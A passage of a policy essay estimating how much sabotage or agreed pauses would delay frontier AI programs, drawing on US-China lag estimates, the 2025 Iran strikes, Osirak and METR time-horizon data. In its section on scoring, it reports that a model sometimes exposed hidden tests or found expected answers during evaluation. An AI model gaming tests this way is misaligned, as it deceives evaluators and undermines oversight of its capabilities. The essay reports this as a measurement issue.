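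The threshold also covers only the final training run. Denain and Wu found that such runs take about 10% to 23% of developers' research compute, so a laboratory with just enough compute for a frontier run would have none left for the experiments that make the run worthwhile. If final runs took a tenth of research compute, a laboratory training on 100,000 chips would need about a million in all. The surviving 470,000 chips, many of them weaker, would not be enough. The argument therefore holds for matching one particular model but is too optimistic about staying at the frontier.

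### How far ahead is the United States?

Researchers usually estimate the American lead by scoring models on a set of tests, taking the best Chinese model, and looking up when an American model first did as well. Epoch AI did this with its capabilities index and found an average lag of seven months. Estimates differ mainly because researchers choose different tests and models.

CAISI (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, shows how much the tests matter. In April 2026 the center evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It had committed to the benchmarks beforehand and kept some unpublished so that developers could not have trained on the answers. It then fitted a statistical model from educational testing, in which the chance of success depends on the difference between an AI model's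 ability and a task's difficulty, each expressed as a single level.

On this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as able as GPT-5, which was eight months older. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro matched models two months old. CAISI's scores also show the capability gap directly. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260 points against V4 Pro's 800, so its odds of solving any given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solved half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

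The lag also depends on the type of task. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched the June model with an American model from the previous December for overall ability, but with one from February for cyber operations. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar lag on 70 narrow cyber tasks, with open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. AISI found a somewhat longer gap on tasks with many steps.

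Kimi K3's release in July made the American lead look even shorter. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month lead, and that this lead might have collapsed. Part of its evidence was Arena, which ranks models by which answers users prefer, and where Kimi K3 finished ahead of Anthropic's former flagship model. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. The assessment did not convert these scores into a lag in months. The two findings are compatible, because users may prefer a model's answers even if it is much weaker at long tasks.

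Most later estimates of the gap are longer. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, and 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American models. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) expected in late November that the gap could reach nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation.

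| Estimate | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, from January 2026 | 4 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's benchmarks | about 8 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek's benchmarks | about 2 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber operations | about 4 |
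| AISI, in Clark | Open models, narrow cyber tasks | 4 to 7 |
| 80,000 Hours | Best Chinese models, dozens of tests | 6.5 |
| ChinaTalk | Chinese and American AI generally | 6 to 7 |
| Freedom Frequency | Leading laboratories, no method given | 6 to 9 |

Excluding results on the developer's own choice of benchmarks, recent estimates of the American lead over China run from four to nine months. That range is wide enough to change which country would lead after an attack. If sabotage delayed every American developer by six months and left China unharmed, China would be two months ahead on the shortest estimate and three months behind on the longest.

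All of these figures compare models that testers can access, and a company's best model may be unreleased. ChinaTalk considers what would happen if American laboratories held back new models for six more months of safety testing. Chinese models would appear to catch up, because the American models available for comparison would be older. But Chinese developers would also go about six months without new American models to learn from, so the true gap might stay the same or widen. An attack that delayed only American releases would have a similar effect on the published figures.

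### When the attacker shares the supplier

In the table, A can damage B without harming itself, which is hard when both countries depend on the same companies. Astral Codex Ten notes that Chinese developers still train mainly on Nvidia chips, bought before the export controls or smuggled in since, and that the United States relies on TSMC for its chips. A stoppage at a chip maker that supplies both countries would delay both.

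The two countries' delays would be unequal. CSIS projects that about half of the chips China added in 2024 and 2025 were Nvidia models made for the Chinese market, and the other half came from Huawei. Suppose a stoppage cut China's additions by half and America's by nine tenths, because America has fewer suppliers outside TSMC. Once each country's whole stock reflected the shortage, the logarithmic conversion would give a delay of about three months for China and ten for the United States. An American lead of seven months would disappear, and frontier capability would arrive about ten months late.

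These cuts are illustrative, and China's delay would probably be longer. Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's, so half of the chips provide less than half of the compute, and Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to copy. If the United States had caused the stoppage to hold China back, it would have lost most or all of its own lead. China would have gained on the United States by causing it, but would also have delayed its own program. The leader therefore has more reason than the follower to avoid disrupting shared suppliers, so long as the follower has a domestic industry to fall back on.

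Retaliation can also delay the attacker, and so can preparing for it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that protecting AI development against sabotage would take so much time and effort that it would seriously reduce a country's competitiveness. A country that expects retaliation has to do some of this work before it attacks, and the country it threatens may do it even if no attack comes. A credible threat can therefore delay both programs without damaging any chips, and it changes the lead only if one side puts more into protection than the other.

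### Months won by threat and months agreed

In the table, A's program is nine months late both after B's retaliation and after a joint stop, but the delay is probably less useful for safety after retaliation. Safety research uses the same chips as the rest of AI research, so a program that has lost most of its compute can run fewer safety experiments too, and its engineers spend their time on repairs. During a joint stop, the chips and staff are still there, and a government can move them to safety work.

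Fear of a rival also changes how states use extra time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing means giving up some safety for speed, and that one country's decision to race makes its opponent more likely to race too. In the formal model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the value of waiting normally rises with the harm a mistake would cause, but the prospect of coming second reduces it. When the winner's advantage is large enough, competitors deploy early however great the shared catastrophe might be.

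An attack on the leader also makes the next stage of the race closer. B's attack delays the frontier by 11 months but turns A's eight-month lead into a one-month lead for B. In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a lead that short leaves almost no time for safety. The agreed stop delays the frontier by nine months and keeps A's eight-month lead.

A leader can also slow down without a threat or an agreement. ChinaTalk argues that if the United States restricted its laboratories' compute or their use of AI in research, it would lose part of its lead but probably stay ahead. By the logarithmic conversion, halving American compute would remove only about three of the six or seven months of lead. China would also have less to learn from. This implies that a leader could slow down for somewhat longer than Amodei's limit suggests, though ChinaTalk attaches caveats to each scenario.

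Delaney points out that if neither side is confident that the other will comply with an agreement, both face pressure to break it first. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that threats and agreements belong together, arguing that wary rivals would reject a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations, and that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections. If they are right, the agreed months of delay in the last row of the table would not exist without the threats in the rows above it.

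MIRI considers this argument circular. A state needs inspections to know when its rival has crossed the line, but it can demand them only by threatening to act when the line is crossed. To break the circle, it would have to threaten projects or assets that have no clear connection to dangerous AI. MIRI considers such threats apparently unprecedented, expects states to resist them as blackmail, and warns that any resulting transparency would need the utmost scrutiny before anyone could trust it.

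## Could anyone check afterwards how large the delay was?

Checking a capability delay afterwards is hard because the program may hide when it reached a milestone, and the date it would have done so without the damage can only be estimated. Nobody has attacked a frontier AI program on a scale that would test an estimate, and the Gulf strikes hit ordinary cloud services. The closest precedent is the bombing of nuclear programs, and Hendrycks and Khoja liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program by force. Governments have estimated the delays from such bombings in months and years, and have since had time to revise their figures.

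### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. On 21 June the United States struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, as well as the Esfahan complex, where Iran processed uranium and stored some of it. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that a bomb needs. Iran already had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, and weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%.

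*Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) lists at least five estimates of the setback that officials gave within two weeks of the American strikes.

| Who gave the estimate | Setback | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency | "maybe a few months" | The nuclear program |
| Pentagon | One to two years | The nuclear program |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | "many years" | Ability to build nuclear weapons |
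| Tulsi Gabbard, US Director of National Intelligence | "years" | Rebuilding the three bombed sites |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | "matter of months" | Resuming enrichment |

Some of these figures are compatible. Gabbard estimated how long the damaged facilities would be out of operation, while Grossi estimated how soon Iran could start producing again somewhere. Iran could need years to rebuild Natanz but only months to begin enriching uranium at a smaller plant.

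The Defense Intelligence Agency and the Pentagon contradicted each other, because both were describing the whole program. Officials who spoke to CNN about the agency's report said that the enriched uranium had survived and that the centrifuges used to enrich it were largely intact. Secretary of State Marco Rubio instead emphasized that the strikes had destroyed Iran's plant for making uranium metal, which a bomb needs. Analysts usually estimate a shorter delay when they start from what survived than when they start from a missing step. They would disagree in the same way about an AI program that kept its model weights but lost its only large computing cluster.

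The agency also worked fast, issuing its assessment on 23 June, two days after the American strikes (Price and Jalonick, 2025, *New U.S. intelligence report suggests Iran's nuclear program only set back*). By then President Trump had claimed that the strikes "obliterated" the sites. Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, said that they had achieved nothing significant. Both men had an obvious motive for saying so, and the longest estimates came from the two governments that had done the bombing.

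A more careful estimate came in May 2026, when The Straits Times carried a Reuters report on American agencies' conclusions, *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*. Before June 2025, the agencies thought Iran could enrich enough uranium for one weapon and build the bomb in about three to six months. After the strikes, they put the time at nine months to a year. The strikes had therefore added about six months, which is closer to the Defense Intelligence Agency's first estimate than to the Pentagon's. "Up to a year" is the total time Iran would now need, and only half of it is delay, so the finding is easy to misquote.

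The agencies had not changed that estimate after two months of a second war, which began in February 2026. American attacks in that war mainly targeted conventional forces, and as far as outsiders know, Iran still has its enriched uranium.

The revised figure is also an estimate, and nobody has been able to check it on the ground. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since June 2025. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the IAEA made near-daily inspections in Iran before the attacks. The agency now cannot say where 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium are, or in what condition. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that in October 2026 Grossi said there was no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged sites. By then the outage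 had lasted 16 months, while the estimated delay was about six months.

The delay could also be longer than the agencies think. Israel killed more than a dozen leading nuclear scientists in June 2025. David Albright, a former inspector, told Reuters that the killings made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended. Analysts can't measure that loss of skill the way they can count centrifuges from a list.

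### What the Osirak raid changed

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had built for Iraq near Baghdad. Thirty years later, Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* used new Iraqi sources to conclude that the raid set off a covert weapons program that had not existed before, and that it forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The program was inefficient, but within a decade Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. Many people had taken the raid as proof that bombing works, since Iraq never got a bomb.

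Saddam Hussein committed ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money to Tuwaitha, the main research site, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, and by 1987 the program had started work on the weapon itself. *Operation Opera Redux* uses political scientist Scott Silverstone's term "preventive war paradox" for a military success that leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

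How many months the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb depends on what Iraq would have done without it. If Saddam would have used the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb, the slower route delayed him by some years. If he would have kept it for research, the raid brought an Iraqi bomb closer, so the delay is negative. Sceptics of the raid add that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and that its suppliers would probably have cut off the fuel if Iraq had tried. Historians now know a good deal about what Iraq did after 1981, but that has not settled what it would have done without the raid.

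A larger sample would help, but there are few cases. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which countries targeted nuclear facilities. Kreps and Fuhrmann's *Attacking the Atom* examines whether such bombing affects the spread of nuclear weapons. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) introduces that work along with a separate study of why states attack. The reasons for an attack matter when estimating its effect, because governments tend to bomb the programs that frighten them most. A bombed program that later does better than an unbombed one may only have been stronger to begin with.

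The Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* concludes that the record does not support claims that air strikes always achieve the attacker's goals. Strikes may halt a program for a time, but a state with advanced nuclear skills may respond by trying harder. The brief also warns that an attack can drive a program underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. In that case, the attacker overestimates the delay it caused and can no longer measure it.

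Greater effort could reverse an AI delay too. Suppose a program permanently loses half its compute, and its government responds by raising the growth of the remainder from 2.5-fold to threefold a year. The program would catch up with its original path after about three years and ten months, and from then on it would reach every level of compute earlier than planned. An analyst would therefore find a delay after one year but a gain after five.

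### Breakout time, and why AI has no equivalent

Nuclear analysts can at least agree on a unit, breakout time, which is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it decided to do so. They calculate how much enrichment work remains from the amount of uranium the state has and how far it is already enriched, then divide that by the monthly output of the working centrifuges. If an attack destroys half the centrifuges and leaves the uranium, breakout time doubles.

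Even for this unit, news reports don't always follow the definition. Iran International's *Tasnim says US targeted civilian boats, denies speedboat were hit*, which also covers the May 2026 assessment, describes the assessment's measure as the time Iran needs to accumulate enough material. Israel National News' *US report* calls the figure of nine months to a year "breakout time", but Reuters' sources said that this figure included the additional time needed to build the bomb.

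The calculation works because physics fixes the amount of material a bomb needs, and inspectors can weigh what a state has. The IAEA estimates that Iran's stock would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium in AI, since they are hard to make and can be counted. But the number of chips needed for a given capability falls as methods improve. If methods improve threefold a year, it is as if a bomb needed a third as much uranium each year as the year before. A thief can also copy a model's weights without removing the original, which is impossible with uranium.

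AI development also has no fixed endpoint. Models improve by degrees, and experts disagree about which level would be dangerous, whereas a state either has a working bomb or does not. A nuclear program can also wait just short of a bomb. American agencies gave the same estimate of Iran's distance from a bomb in May 2026 as in the summer of 2025. A frontier AI program seldom stands still for that long, so an estimate of its distance from a milestone is out of date within weeks.

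An analyst could still build a rough substitute from the logarithmic conversion. Suppose a program's effective compute grows 15-fold a year and a milestone requires ten times the present level. The program is then about ten months away. If analysts know only that the milestone requires between three and 30 times the present level, it could be five to 15 months away. A permanent loss of half the program's compute adds about three months in every case, or more if research slows as well. An analyst can therefore estimate the delay more precisely than the date the program reaches the milestone.

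Checking the delay is harder than estimating it, because an observer sees only the date the model actually arrives. In this example, the undamaged program produces the model between months 5 and 15, and the damaged program produces it between months 8 and 18. An arrival from month 8 to month 15 is therefore consistent with both ranges.

### How precisely tests can date a model

Testing the program's models might give better evidence than an arrival date. METR's time horizon looks suited to this because its scale converts directly into months, but a single reading is too imprecise to detect a delay of a few months. METR's 95% interval for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it evaluated in March 2026, ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. At one doubling every four months, the ends of that interval are about 11 months of progress apart.

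The interval is wide because METR has too few long tasks. To measure a model, METR needs some tasks that the model solves and some that it fails. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and METR's interval for it was 5 to 66 hours, a range equal to about 15 months of progress. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as saying that they "really mean it" when they call the measurement "extremely noisy".

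It is easier to compare two models than to estimate the time horizon of one. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post from April 2026, predicted that the intervals around METR's horizon estimates would be too wide to show Mythos Preview as significantly better than Opus 4.6. METR replied under the post, agreeing that the intervals are large but saying that they come mostly from uncertainty about the tasks, so differences between models are generally significant. If the tasks are easier than METR thinks, its estimates of every model's horizon are too long by a similar factor, and the number of months between two models hardly changes.

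*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports this. It examines how long the tasks take people, which METR treats as known exactly although it rests on a few attempts per task. A systematic error in those times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, or almost five months of progress. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the doubling time could also be wrong, but this possible bias remains untested.

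To measure the delay, an analyst should therefore test the program's models from before and after the damage on the same tasks, because published scores from different editions of a benchmark aren't comparable. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that new tasks and testing software raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55% and cut the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. At four months per doubling, that moves GPT-5 forward by two and a half months and one GPT-4 version back by almost five, although the models had not changed. The new edition also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Forecasts of progress without the damage differ by two and a half months after one year, depending on which rate is used.

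How cheating is scored can matter more than all of this. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the model sometimes exposed hidden tests or found information about the expected answer. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if it counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it dropped them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The highest and lowest figures are more than 18 months of progress apart, and METR considered none of the three robust.

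Equal multiples on the scale also don't represent equal amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, using the data to determine how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time a person needs to do it. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, so moving from three minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A program whose models were in this flat range would look further behind than it was. The best models left the range some time ago, but forecasts that include the early years are still affected by it.

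*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November 2026, reports that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models continued to improve exponentially on some tasks with checkable answers but did worse on work that needs judgement. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. A damaged program could therefore be on schedule in coding but late in research judgement, and a single figure for the delay would not show the difference.

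Results from companies' own work may give a third answer. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, according to OpenAI and Google data, models handle much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks suggest. At 80% reliability, OpenAI's internal task horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If progress in real work follows the slower trend, a given loss delays it longer.

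### Releases, buildings and unreleased models

Model release dates are public, but they are so irregular that a delay of several weeks would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation. Releases can also continue while training is stopped, as they did during OpenAI's pauses.

Benchmark indices are steadier. At the recent pace, a three-month delay would lower the score on Epoch AI's index by about 3.5 points, which would be noticeable if everyone agreed on what the score would have been without the delay. That has become harder to forecast, because progress seems to be speeding up and nobody is sure by how much.

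METR had an unusually good chance to measure the pace of AI progress when it worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to data on training and compute, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

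With a range that wide, an analyst could miss serious damage. Suppose a program with the same uncertain pace loses compute, and in the following year its models improve as much as they used to in 16 months. If its pace without the damage would have been double the old one, the program is four months behind. If it would have been triple, the program is almost seven months behind, and at 1.3 times the old pace it is not behind. The example assumes that the analyst knows exactly how much the models improved, which is optimistic.

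Including unreleased models can also change the measured pace of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Mythos Preview and no other change in speed. Adding the newer internal models raised Anthropic's estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. An outsider who cannot see such models may misdate a program's progress both before and after the damage.

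Satellite images of construction sites, such as those that SynMax analyses, are good evidence of an outage. They can show when a roof goes back on or a cooling plant starts up, but not how many chips are inside or what the chips are doing. Alder's building reopened after six months, and the images would have been the same whether the delay in capability was two weeks or ten months.

### Can rivals see enough to deter each other?

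The developer whose facilities were damaged has the best information, because it knows its own plans and unreleased models, but it also has reason to mislead. It might exaggerate the delay so that the attacker does not return, or understate it to keep its investors and make attacks seem ineffective.

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that states could not monitor each other's AI programs well enough for MAIM to work, even before an attack. Compute, chips and data centers are the easiest things to observe but may be poor guides to progress. For example, DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because much of its performance came from better algorithms. A breakthrough might also come too fast for spies to report it, and development may take place at many sites. Spying is also dangerous, because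 a state that catches a spy cannot easily tell whether the spy came to monitor the program or to steal from it.

Arnold is most concerned about two mistakes the United States could make. It might see China collecting chips for a national cloud service, take this for a race to superintelligence, and attack for no reason. It might also miss a new model architecture and do nothing until it was too late.

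Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the risk of war but say that any race to superintelligence has this problem, with or without a policy of deterrence. They think that, on most projections, automated AI research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to notice and act. They also expect visibility to improve as states adopt measures such as verifying the location of chips and using AI to help inspect data centers. They argue that a threat can work without a precise line, as with the American threat to answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

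They are right that abandoning deterrence would not make rivals easier to watch. But both sides are arguing about whether a dangerous project would be noticed in time, and an attacker also has to judge afterwards how long a delay it caused. If a state believes that each act of sabotage gains it a year when it gains only two months, it will wait the full year before acting again, and its rival will have ten months of undisturbed progress.

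Iran's case suggests that inspections may fail after an attack, when they would be needed to measure the delay. A law that took effect on 1 July 2025 requires assurances about the safety of Iran's facilities and scientists before cooperation with the IAEA can resume. The Business Times notes that military action twice followed IAEA findings within 18 months, and that Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for the strikes. A government that had let inspectors into its data centers would probably expel them if an attack destroyed one of the centers. The attacker would then have to rely again on satellites, spies and published models to estimate the delay. Inspections are therefore more useful for supporting an agreement than for measuring the effects of sabotage.

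### What an estimate should state

Later evidence will rarely correct a bad estimate, so readers need to be able to judge it from its assumptions. For example, the claim that losing 90% of its chips would delay a program by four months follows from the formula given earlier only under conditions that the claim omits.

| What to state | Assumption behind the four months | Delay under other assumptions |
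|---|---|---|
| Milestone | The compute planned for one year after the damage | About 8 months for today's level of compute; about 2 months for the capability planned for next year |
| Baseline | Compute would have grown 2.5-fold a year | About 2 months at fourfold growth; about 14 months at 1.5-fold |
| Recovery | All planned deliveries arrive on time | 30 months if purchases shrink in proportion to the surviving chips |
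| Whose lead | None, since four months is the program's own delay | A seven-month lead falls to three if the rival is unharmed, and stays at seven if the rival also loses four |

The range needs the most care because it mixes two kinds of uncertainty. An analyst can give an interval for growth rates, but whether investors keep buying chips is closer to a choice between two scenarios. Averaging the four-month delay in one with the 30-month delay in the other gives 17 months, which would not occur in either. It is better to give each scenario its own interval and a probability.

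Of the figures on Iran, the later American assessment comes closest to this standard. It gives a milestone (one finished bomb), a baseline (three to six months before the strikes) and a range. It leaves out how fast Iran could rebuild if it tried. It also leaves out anyone's lead, but a lead matters less when the aim is to stop a state from getting a bomb at all.

An estimate should also include the date of its evidence, since early estimates can be badly wrong, as AWS's first one in the Gulf was. It should list the observations that would change it. For an AI program, the most informative facts are whether a copy of the unfinished model survived, whether suppliers are still delivering chips, and whether the government has taken over other companies' compute. These facts are available within weeks, long before any new model could confirm the delay.
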